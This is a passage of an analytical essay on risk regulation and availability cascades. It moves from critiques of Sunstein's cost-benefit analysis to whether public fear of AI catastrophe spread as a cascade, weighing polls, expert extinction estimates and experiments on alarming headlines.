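Some legal scholars object that experts can't keep values out of the calculation. One of them, Amy Sinden, used Sunstein's own research against him in *Cass Sunstein's Cost-Benefit Lite*. Sunstein had studied the EPA's analysis of a limit on arsenic in drinking water and found that reasonable people could put the benefits anywhere from $13 million, far below the rule's cost, to $3.4 billion, far above it.

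Part of the range comes from discounting, which counts future costs and benefits for less than present ones. An annual rate of 7 per cent cut the value of a life in the arsenic analysis from $6.1 million to $1.1 million, the reduction that rate produces over about twenty-five years. It is plainly a question of values whether a death from cancer in twenty-five years should count for less than a fifth as much as a death today, but it enters the analysis as a percentage. Over longer periods the results become absurd. At 5 per cent, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today.

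The result also depends on how analysts ask about value. People usually demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and poor people can pay less than rich people for the same protection. Sinden concluded that cost-benefit analysis would not protect officials from pressure groups, because each group could hire an economist to defend the number it preferred, and that it would make decisions harder for ordinary citizens to follow. She favoured rules such as feasibility standards, which take some account of cost when limiting pollution but put no price on lives. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling went further in *Priceless*, which Sunstein reviewed in The New Republic under the title *Your Money or Your Life*. They regard cost-benefit analysis as a pseudo-science that blinds people to the values at stake.

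Sunstein had answers to much of this. He never claimed that money measures everything that matters. In 1994 he called it "obtuse" to measure diverse goods on one scale, and observed that nobody offers a friend cash to make up for a cancelled lunch. He defends cost-benefit analysis as a rough, practical check on inconsistent decisions. In his view, officials should describe in words whatever they can't price, and may depart from the result if they give a good reason, for example that children or poor people bear most of the risk. He thought that even the arsenic analysis was useful, because it showed exactly why the decision was difficult.

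These answers are a fairly good response to the charge of moral blindness, but they are also a considerable concession to Kahan. If officials may pick a figure between $13 million and $3.4 billion and then depart from the result, they are making a political choice, and Sunstein must still explain why specialists should make it. Sinden's alternative has a similar weakness, because somebody must decide how expensive a measure can be and still count as feasible. Publishing the whole range at least lets citizens see that science has not settled the matter.

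### Who imposes the risk

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (2005) objected to *Laws of Fear* on the ground that people have a right to know about the dangers others impose on them and to consent to or refuse those dangers. She wrote that those who profit from pollution "bear responsibility for its risks", whether or not the victims are rational. She also complained that Sunstein would make people pay to avoid industrial risks that kill 100 people in every million, and that his method lets regulators value a rich person's life at ten times a poor person's.

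The argument about responsibility is strong because it doesn't depend on how likely harm is. If a company's waste seeps into a family's cellar, the company has wronged the family even if nobody falls ill. But officials can't use the argument to decide how much to spend. A rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid driving, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it.

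According to Shrader-Frechette, Sunstein replies on equality that giving poor people the same protection as rich people can harm the poor, because the money is then not available for economic production. This reply is reasonable if poor families pay for the protection themselves, say through higher water bills, but much weaker if the polluter pays, because the families then give up nothing to get it.

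Shrader-Frechette also accused Sunstein of wanting to keep people ignorant of pollution risks if they would respond irrationally. In a passage that Kahan quotes, Sunstein says that discussing a very unlikely danger tends to increase fear, and that government's best approach may be to "change the subject". Changing the subject is milder than concealing a risk, but it is hard to reconcile with the public website of risk estimates that he and Kuran had proposed in 1999.

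### Fear as a harm

The legal scholar Matthew Adler treats fear as a harm in itself, which a cost-benefit analysis should count along with deaths and illness. On this view, officials have a reason to act on a mistaken fear without pretending to share it. Suppose 2,000 people live in fear of a dump that is safe, and each would value a day free of that fear at $10. The analysis would count their fear as a cost of $7.3 million a year.

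Independent tests, or a local board with the power to order repairs, might relieve the same fear for much less money than digging up the dump, so the fear alone doesn't show that government should dig it up. Counting relief from fear as a benefit also gives campaigners an incentive to spread fear, because every newly frightened person increases the measured benefit of the rule they want. An availability cascade could therefore help to justify the regulation that campaigners demand. Officials who act as though a danger were real may also frighten people who had been calm.

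### Whom to move from Love Canal

In August 1978, Health Commissioner Whalen planned to move only pregnant women and children under two. An expert with a limited budget might well choose the same plan. If the chemicals were ten times as dangerous to a fetus as to an adult, moving a pregnant woman would prevent at least ten times as much harm as moving another adult, at the same cost.

Sunstein's rule would let Whalen ignore the inference that everyone was in danger if it was false. But he could not show that it was false, and residents who believed his own emergency declaration were not making the kind of mistake the rule lets officials disregard. The rule would also require him to consider the complaint of unfairness, since Sunstein accepts that concern for fairness is a value.

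Kahan would reasonably ask what the other families inferred from the plan about their standing with the state, but his theory gives no reason to think that they would have wanted to leave if they had known they were safe. Some might have gladly stayed, while others might still have wanted to go because they could not sell their houses or did not want to live beside a company's waste. Christiansen and Hallsson's approach would be to test the houses, explain the results and then ask the families whether they wanted to leave, but that takes months and Whalen had to decide at once.

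In the meantime, the state could have offered to move all the families nearest the canal temporarily. If the tests were reassuring, that would have been easier to reverse than buying their homes. The offer would have cost more than Whalen's plan, but it might have prevented some of the fear that the plan provoked. Under Adler's approach, that fear would count against the plan.

The families had not agreed to live with the waste, so on Shrader-Frechette's view, those who had profited from dumping it should have paid to move them. Instead, the state paid for the first relocation.

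## Who calls concern about AI an availability cascade, and what would show it?

Many people now fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and critics of this fear often sound like Kuran and Sunstein on Love Canal and Alar. But most of these critics speak of panic, hype or rumour, and few use the term "availability cascade". The distinction matters because to call a fear a cascade is to make a claim about how it spread, which evidence can support or refute.

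### Who uses the term

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applied the term "availability cascade" to AI after Jacob Coxon's much-publicised resignation in September 2026 from Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude. Coxon warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. Lichtenberg pointed out that other researchers had said much the same when they resigned but reached far fewer people.

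| Resignation | Date | Views of the post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike, from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

Lichtenberg suggested two reasons for the difference. Americans had turned against data centres, the buildings that house AI companies' computers, earlier in 2026, so Coxon had a more receptive audience. An availability cascade may also have started for a reason as trivial as which accounts shared the post first. Lichtenberg didn't use the term to dismiss Coxon, and he noted that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. The post's reach therefore makes Coxon neither more nor less credible than Leike or Sharma.

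The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen never mentions AI in his essay *Availability Cascades*, though he calls Kuran and Sunstein's idea the most important he has come across in twenty years and uses it to explain the news, politics, activism and social media. He also warns readers that they can't judge how important a topic is by whether it has set off a cascade.

Andreessen separately attacked fear of AI in a 2023 manifesto of nearly 7,000 words, which Guzman (2023) summarised as telling people to stop "freaking out". According to Shin (2023), he said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), a page on the firm's site, lists announcements of AI investments under his name. Strict regulation could therefore cost him money, which is a reason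 to check his arguments carefully but doesn't refute them.

### Panic, rumour and hype

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley come close to describing a cascade in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024). They use "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. They see a turning point in February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Coverage then "snowballed into a competition of headlines", and in June *Time* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover.

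Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues accept that AI can pose real threats. They count religious language, references to *The Terminator* and calls for sweeping controls among the signs of a technopanic. These signs may identify an overheated article, but they don't show how its readers formed their beliefs.

James Lewis goes further in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He describes "a self-reinforcing cycle of warnings", in which companies and commentators tell frightening stories because these draw larger audiences than happy ones. His account is nearly the same as Kuran and Sunstein's theory, though he doesn't name it.

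Lewis assumes the warnings are wrong and asks only why people make them. His evidence is a list of earlier fears, such as mass famine and overpopulation, that came to nothing. Anyone can make such a list by leaving out the warnings that came true, and one of his own examples arguably came true. A pundit said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. Covid-19 followed almost at once and killed 7 million by Lewis's count.

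Other writers use "panic" for narrower complaints. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some changes, are enough to deal with AI, a view that someone very worried about AI could share. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, calls anxiety about AI rational but the public conversation that September "absurd and irresponsible". Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, accuses influential commentators of blurring fact and fiction about AI and cyberattacks. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* (2025) warns that a moral panic could produce hasty laws that outlast the fear.

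Some critics think fear of AI serves the companies that spread it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction advertise how powerful the technology is. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts cigarette makers, who agreed in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research, with AI companies, which talk constantly about possible future dangers. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, and Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, object that such talk distracts from more immediate problems, such as military uses of AI.

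If these critics are right, the companies are availability entrepreneurs. That wouldn't show that a cascade took place, since many campaigns fail. The sales-pitch theory also fits Coxon badly. He told Axios that he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

### Four tests

Kuran and Sunstein define an availability cascade precisely enough to test. The first three rows of this table concern how a belief spreads, and the last concerns whether it is wrong. Critics who use the term as a criticism also have to show that the belief is wrong.

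| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People take the belief from others' statements | They become more worried on learning that others are worried, without hearing any new reason | They become worried separately, through using AI or studying the evidence |
| Some people hide doubts to protect their reputation | They express less worry in anonymous polls than under their own names | They express as much worry anonymously, or more |
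| Public mention itself raises belief | Worry rises and falls with coverage, even when nothing new has happened | Worry follows events and discoveries, and persists when coverage falls |
| The belief is mistaken | Good evidence shows that the danger is much smaller than people think | Good evidence supports the fear |

The size of Coxon's audience can't settle the first claim, because many people who saw the post may not have believed it, and those who did may not have alarmed anyone else. Even in a single room, it can be hard to tell whether people are reacting to a warning or to each other. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, recalls a student prank in which he and his friends ran into a packed computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading. People screamed, ran out and pulled cables from machines that were already off. They had all heard the announcement, but they could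 also see one another panicking.

Coxon's readers also got some new information. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Readers who became more worried by this had learned it from someone in a position to know about the company's plans.

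Two other Anthropic researchers backed Coxon, but it's unclear how much their agreement adds. Kuran and Sunstein say that a cascade can be local, for example within a group of activists, and colleagues at one company may have learned their fears from each other. But they also say that a cascade may not move people who have much private information. If fear of AI spread mainly through ignorance, specialists should be the least afraid, but some of them are among the most afraid.

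The little evidence about hidden opinions suggests that people were hiding fear, not doubt. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post in which Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but expressed fear in private. In *AI 185 preference cascade* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that people "finally were admitting" that they thought AI might well kill everyone. Kuran had used the same idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised everyone. If Mowshowitz is right, some of the sudden alarm in September 2026 came from people revealing what they already believed.

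Coxon and Mowshowitz share the fear, however, and Coxon was describing private conversations that outsiders can't check. The pressure may also differ from place to place. A researcher who doubts the danger may find it awkward to say so at a company where senior colleagues expect a disaster. Anonymous polls inside the companies would help show whether people there are hiding fear, doubt or both.

A false alarm in November 2026 fits the third claim better. According to *The 'AI Fear Arbitrage'* (Parekh, 2026), a rumour that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, the encryption behind much online banking, spread from social media to local television news. People online urged others to fill water jugs and print their documents. Anthropic published the research that evening, and the internet was still working. Few of those who passed on the rumour can have had any evidence of their own, so it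 probably spread largely because people heard others repeat it. But people could check this rumour against a paper within a day, faster than anyone can check a prediction about superintelligence.

The same tests apply to optimism about AI. A manager who buys AI software because competitors have bought it is relying on other people's apparent beliefs, and an engineer who keeps quiet about the software's failures to avoid looking old-fashioned is hiding doubts. Andreessen himself counts startup founders as availability entrepreneurs, whose job is to set off a cascade of interest in what they sell.

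In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a public debate that swung toward worry about AI and then away from it. He says that when worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top". By 2025 and 2026, in his view, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions instead. The evidence about AI's dangers did not reverse in those two years, so something else must have caused much of the swing.

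### Is the fear mistaken?

The NRDC's and EPA's 1989 estimates of Alar's cancer risk differed by a factor of about 26, but better animal tests and dietary data could narrow the gap. Researchers have no comparable way to narrow estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, because animal trials can't show what a superintelligence would do to people.

The Associated Press's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that debate over whether such scenarios are plausible had intensified after several executives endorsed slowing AI development. Specialists' estimates vary widely. The figures in the table come from New Humanist, except Hubinger's, which Lichtenberg reported.

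| Who | Outcome | Period | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | AI wipes out humanity | Not given | Well below 1% |
| AI experts in a 2023 survey (median) | Superintelligence causes extinction or permanent loss of human control | 100 years | 5% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | AI wipes out humanity, without strong regulation | 30 years | 10% |
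| Dario Amodei | AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | Not given | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence | Not given | Near certainty |

These people were answering different questions, so the gaps between their figures can be misleading. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would be about 1 per cent a year, while a 5 per cent chance over a century would be about 0.05 per cent a year, roughly a twentieth as much. Only the survey's figure represents more than one person's opinion, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023.

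Whether the public is mistaken depends on what people believe. Someone who sees a small but real chance that AI will cause a catastrophe agrees with the typical expert in the survey. Someone certain that everyone will die within ten years is far more pessimistic than Hubinger, who is much more worried than most of those experts were.

Specialists could also be wrong as a group. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts consistently overestimate dangers from their own field, that forecasts more than five years ahead are almost useless for policy, and that counting experts who share the same biases is a poor substitute for evidence. These are good reasons to distrust Hinton's 10 per cent, but the weakness of long-range forecasts is equally a reason to distrust LeCun's near-zero. The post also mentions that the base rate of human extinction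 is zero, while admitting that this is only mildly comforting. That rate is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to record any other.

Other sceptics reject the picture of the future behind the estimates. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. A Lawfare review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called its central thesis, that superintelligence would kill everyone, "unproven" because it depended on open questions. That is a fair criticism of their certainty, but an unproven danger may still be real. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the possible outcomes of the most advanced AI, so probabilities lose much of their meaning.

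Critics have therefore not shown that the fear is a mistake. They can fairly say that the most alarmed people claim to know too much, but so do people who confidently dismiss the fear.

### Sunstein on catastrophes with unknown odds

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks what government should do when people can describe a terrible outcome but can't say how likely it is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it in 1921 from risk, where the odds are known. AI is one of Sunstein's examples, though he does not call fear of it an availability cascade. He asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm in the next fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and implies that nobody has a basis for choosing.

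Many economists reply that people's actions reveal the probabilities they assign to events. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer odds from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs may have no idea what the real odds are.

One rule for such cases is maximin, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought it made sense when people can't estimate the probabilities, care little about what they might gain by taking the chance, and might suffer an outcome they could hardly accept. AI may meet the first and last of these conditions, but Sunstein thinks eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He therefore recommends comparing how much worse the worst case is with how much people would lose by avoiding it.

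Suppose three policies have the outcomes below, on an invented scale where zero is life without advanced AI. Nobody knows how likely any outcome is.

| Policy | Best case | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build as fast as possible | 100 | −1,000 |
| Slow down and test | 90 | −100 |
| Ban advanced AI | 0 | 0 |

Strict maximin selects the ban. Under Sunstein's comparison, slowing down is easy to justify because it gives up 10 points in the best case and improves the worst case by 900. Reasonable people could disagree about going on to a ban, which gives up another 90 points to improve the worst case by 100. They could also dispute the numbers. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases soon would say that even a short delay gives up far more than 10 points.

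Sunstein doesn't think pure uncertainty is common, since regulators can often put some limits on the odds. But he concludes that it is "reasonable to take strong protective measures" when the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise. He names AI as one example. If people take too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". Lawfare has published a similar argument for regulating AI.

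Sunstein treats AI very differently from Alar. He usually answers public fear by replacing a bad estimate of the risk with a better one, but he doubts that anyone has a better one for AI. He also can't easily accuse people of neglecting a probability that nobody knows. His conclusion doesn't show that the fear is correct, but it means officials could reasonably act on the danger even if much of the public got its fear from other people.

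Sunstein also discusses two habits that John Maynard Keynes thought people use when they can't know the odds. One is to assume that the future will resemble the past. Sunstein's example is someone who concludes that AI will do no horrific harm because earlier technologies did none, which is close to Lewis's argument. The other is to copy the majority. Keynes described a society in which everyone is trying to copy everyone else, which Kuran and Sunstein would recognise as an informational cascade. Keynes thought both habits were unreliable, so we can't learn much about how dangerous AI is from the record of past panics or the number of worried people.

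Sunstein notes that earlier writers used maximin to argue against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and says both examples now look "badly out of date". The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose version of the rule Sunstein discusses, would apply it only to realistic threats. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic is already judging its probability. LeCun would presumably say that extinction by AI is not a realistic threat, and Hubinger would say that it is.

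## What do we know about why people worry about AI?

Pollsters have often measured how much Americans worry about AI but have done much less to find out why. A worried person may be predicting a disaster, objecting to how companies and governments are handling the technology, or doing both, and only the prediction can be an error in Sunstein's sense.

### How worried people say they are

In late September 2026 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, rather than too slowly or at about the right pace, as did 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

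People can answer that AI is developing "too fast" for quite different reasons. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose worry was a forecast about jobs. He could picture driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. They also spoke to Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, who objected to who is in charge, complaining that the government was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted.

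Wording matters even more in polls about extinction. The table compares a September poll from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 2023 YouGov poll, and a poll of 3,008 registered voters described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
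| YouGov, 2023 | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race"? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said it was likely |

The polls differ in timing as well as wording. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could consistently tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and tell Jain that extinction is unlikely. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reads the 73 per cent as people who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten human survival. That is fair if "risk" means any chance worth worrying about, but the figure does not show that three-quarters of Americans expect AI to cause human extinction.

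Some of the 73 per cent may be worried about people misusing AI rather than about rogue machines. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Others may have had no settled view. Eileen Yam, who directs science research at the Pew Research Center, told 80,000 Hours that when Pew offers "not sure" on AI questions, sometimes up to about a fifth of people choose it. By comparison, only 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer to the question about survival.

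Jain's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues, and 6 per cent named AI. Of all voters, 27 per cent thought extinction likely, including 25 per cent who did not name AI and about 2 per cent who did. Believing that AI will probably end humanity made almost no difference to whether people treated it as a priority. About 7 per cent of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else (4 out of 73).

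Someone who neglects probability would react strongly to such a horrifying outcome, but these voters did not. Some may expect extinction only in the distant future, or think no politician could prevent it. Others may have agreed with an alarming statement without believing it, which is the problem Kahan found with survey questions about evolution.

Feelings about AI also vary widely between countries. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos measures nervousness by asking whether people agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". According to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 63 per cent of Americans agreed in one such poll. The answers don't distinguish people who expect a catastrophe from people who merely dislike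 talking to a chatbot.

A separate Gallup survey found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Kuran and Sunstein might explain such differences between countries by social processes, as they did with French and American views of nuclear power. But people in these countries also have different jobs to lose and different reasons to trust their governments.

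### Do alarming stories make people worry?

The best experimental evidence is about the effect of news headlines. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms (such as bias), or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more than extinction did.

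So alarming coverage can raise alarm, as the availability heuristic predicts. But the order of people's worries changed less, which a theory that people simply fear whatever they last read about would not predict. An effect measured right after people read a headline may also fade within days. A headline can inform people as well as frighten them. Someone who learns for the first time that prominent scientists fear extinction has some reason to take the idea more seriously.

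Stories also change which harms people think of. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), one group listed possible harms without a story, another read a story first, and a third read a story and discussed it. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types and measured how evenly they were spread. The first group's answers were as varied as if they had been divided equally among 5 types, compared with about 8 for the second group and 13 for the third. Only the third group mentioned political harms or violence.

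Stories therefore bring more examples to mind, but the spread of answers doesn't show whether people then judged those harms more likely, as the availability heuristic predicts. People who had overlooked a real harm may also have gained a more accurate picture.

A better test would separate vividness from argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a design that could do this, but its participants were AI experts. Some read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's case for worrying about whether AI will share human aims, others read a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a comparison group read a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential danger. If the scenario increased ordinary readers' worry much more than the argument did, that would be good evidence for Sunstein's side.

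Campaigners have their own evidence about what persuades people. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a consultancy's tests of messages on liberals and conservatives. The claim that AI makes people dumber did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber, though they were more willing to believe it about children. A message that AI is "dehumanizing" did much better, and slightly better with liberals than with conservatives. These tests can't tell us about the whole country, but the poor response to the "dumber" claim fits Kuran and Sunstein's view that people resist a cascade when they have information of their own. The better response to "dehumanizing" suggests that an appeal to values can persuade people even when a factual claim doesn't.

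The experiment most relevant to an availability cascade is missing. Researchers would tell some people that most Americans are worried about AI, without giving them any new facts about AI, and test whether they became more worried than a comparison group. Hoes and Gilardi's study used headlines, so it can't separate the effect of other people's worry from the effect of what the headlines reported.

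### Does worry follow the news?

Trends give weaker evidence, but some of it favours the cascade theory. The share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race fell from 46 per cent in the first YouGov poll to 43 per cent when YouGov (2023) asked again that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* put it at 36 per cent by late 2024. AI became much more capable over those months, so concern can't simply have risen with its capabilities. One plausible explanation is that publicity about extinction fell. Another is that people had begun to use chatbots and found them less frightening than they expected.

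Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed it in September 2026 make a useful test because they reached many people quickly. They can't have created most of the worry. In May, YouGov had already found that 71 per cent of respondents thought AI was advancing too fast, as TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reported. The Associated Press figure of 64 per cent came after the warnings. The two organisations use different samples, so the lower figure doesn't show that worry fell, but there is no sign of a surge.

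Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the warnings. In March, 55 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and at the end of September 53 per cent did. But the warnings were about human survival, and people could become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life. Measuring the effect on that fear would have required interviewing the same people about extinction before and after the warnings and recording what they had read. Without such a study, we don't know how much of the 73 per cent was new.

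### Dread, fairness and control

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applied a simplified form of Slovic's method to AI. In the study, 1,100 people in Germany considered 71 statements about what AI might do in future, in fields from medicine to warfare. They rated how likely, risky and beneficial each development would be, and how good or bad it would be overall. Ratings of risk and benefit together accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in the overall judgments, while ratings of likelihood were not significantly related to those judgments.

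This does not show probability neglect, because participants were estimating whether a development would happen, not whether it would hurt anyone. A person can consistently think that AI weapons are both likely and bad. The 96 per cent figure also has the same weaknesses as Slovic's near-perfect correlations, since it describes group averages and a single good or bad feeling could have shaped all the ratings.

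More specific questions are more informative. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) had people judge 100 uses of AI, including whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural and whether it made people less accountable. They rated letting AI decide when to launch conventional weapons as the riskiest use. But they rated a romantic relationship with a robot as the most unnatural, and thought that citing an AI's advice to justify a personal decision reduced accountability the most. People can object to either of these last two uses without expecting many deaths.

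Survey answers about control follow the same pattern. About eight in ten adults in the Associated Press poll said it was extremely or very important for government to keep AI under human control. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a majority wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that people were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims. A wrongly refused claim can hurt a patient, but it doesn't seem like the kind of catastrophe Slovic's participants dreaded, and people seem to want somebody they can argue with.

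Many people also distrust those who build and regulate AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. According to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 67 per cent had little or no confidence that government could regulate AI, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Slovic would expect people with this little trust to discount reassurance from companies or government. But fear could also cause distrust, since someone who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous has a reason to stop trusting those who build it.

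Researchers have paid less attention to fairness than to trust, but polls suggest that it matters. TechRadar reported that Americans expected AI to put low-paid workers at risk while benefiting high earners and technology companies. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, found pessimism about economic inequality as well as jobs across 37 countries.

None of these surveys shows how much each quality contributes to fear of AI. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* has nearly the right data. It collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, vaccination and nuclear energy, on nine of the qualities Slovic's programme uses, but its purpose was to test how well computer models of language could predict such ratings. We still need a study closer to Friedman's, in which people compare AI with other dangers on deaths, fairness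 and responsibility, and then say which danger government should spend more on.

### Has AI become a political issue?

If cultural cognition explains fear of AI, people with different worldviews should differ in how much they fear it. Polls usually record party or ideology rather than Kahan's scales, so they test this only roughly. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that conservatives were more wary of AI. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the parties were level, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025).

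Since then Democrats have become the more worried party. The table adds figures from YouGov (2026) and from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Date | Answer | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% |
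| 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

Kahan's 2014 survey gives a way to judge how "hot" AI has become. Political outlook accounted for at least a quarter of the variation in people's views of guns and global warming, but for hardly any of it in their views of artificial sweeteners. For a yes-or-no answer from two groups of equal size, the share is the square of half the gap, divided by the overall share saying yes times the share saying no. In the last row the gap is 22 points and the average is 65 per cent:

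0.11² ÷ (0.65 × 0.35) = 0.053, or about 5 per cent

The same calculation gives about 3 per cent for the question about ending humanity and 6 per cent for the question about very serious risks. Sorting people into two parties and two answers hides some of the relationship, so the true figures could be twice as large or more. Even then, they would be well below those for guns or global warming. AI divides people politically more than sweeteners do, but it is not yet one of the most divisive risks.

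The reversal is hard to explain for any theory that says deep values determine what people fear, because Americans' preferences about hierarchy and equality can't have changed much between 2023 and 2026. The Washington Times (2026) links the parties' diverging views of AI companies to a new administration that favours deregulating AI and building more of it. If so, people are following politicians they trust. Kahan could reply that this kind of trust is the main mechanism in his theory, while Kuran and Sunstein could reply that partisans copying one another is an informational cascade within each party.

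Cultural theory can also explain both the original pattern and its reverse too easily. Conservatives might fear a technology that upsets the established order, and egalitarians might fear one that makes large companies more powerful. To test the theory fairly, researchers would use Kahan's scales and state in advance which group should fear which use of AI. An October 2025 survey of 16 AI worries gives a hint of what they might find. Travis M. reported on the website Clearer Thinking that politics had no significant effect on overall concern, but that conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination.

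*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) claims more support for Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory than its evidence provides. It sorted Americans into four groups by their views of AI and found that the groups also differed in how much they worried about local road safety. It treats this consistent pattern as what the theory predicts, but the theory says that people with different worldviews fear different things. If people who worry more about AI also worry more about traffic, the reason could simply be that some people worry more in general.

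### The public and the specialists

Pew Research Center (2025) asked the American public and about a thousand AI experts the same questions in 2024. The two groups disagreed sharply about what AI would do, but hardly at all about who should control it.

| Answer | Public | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
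| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
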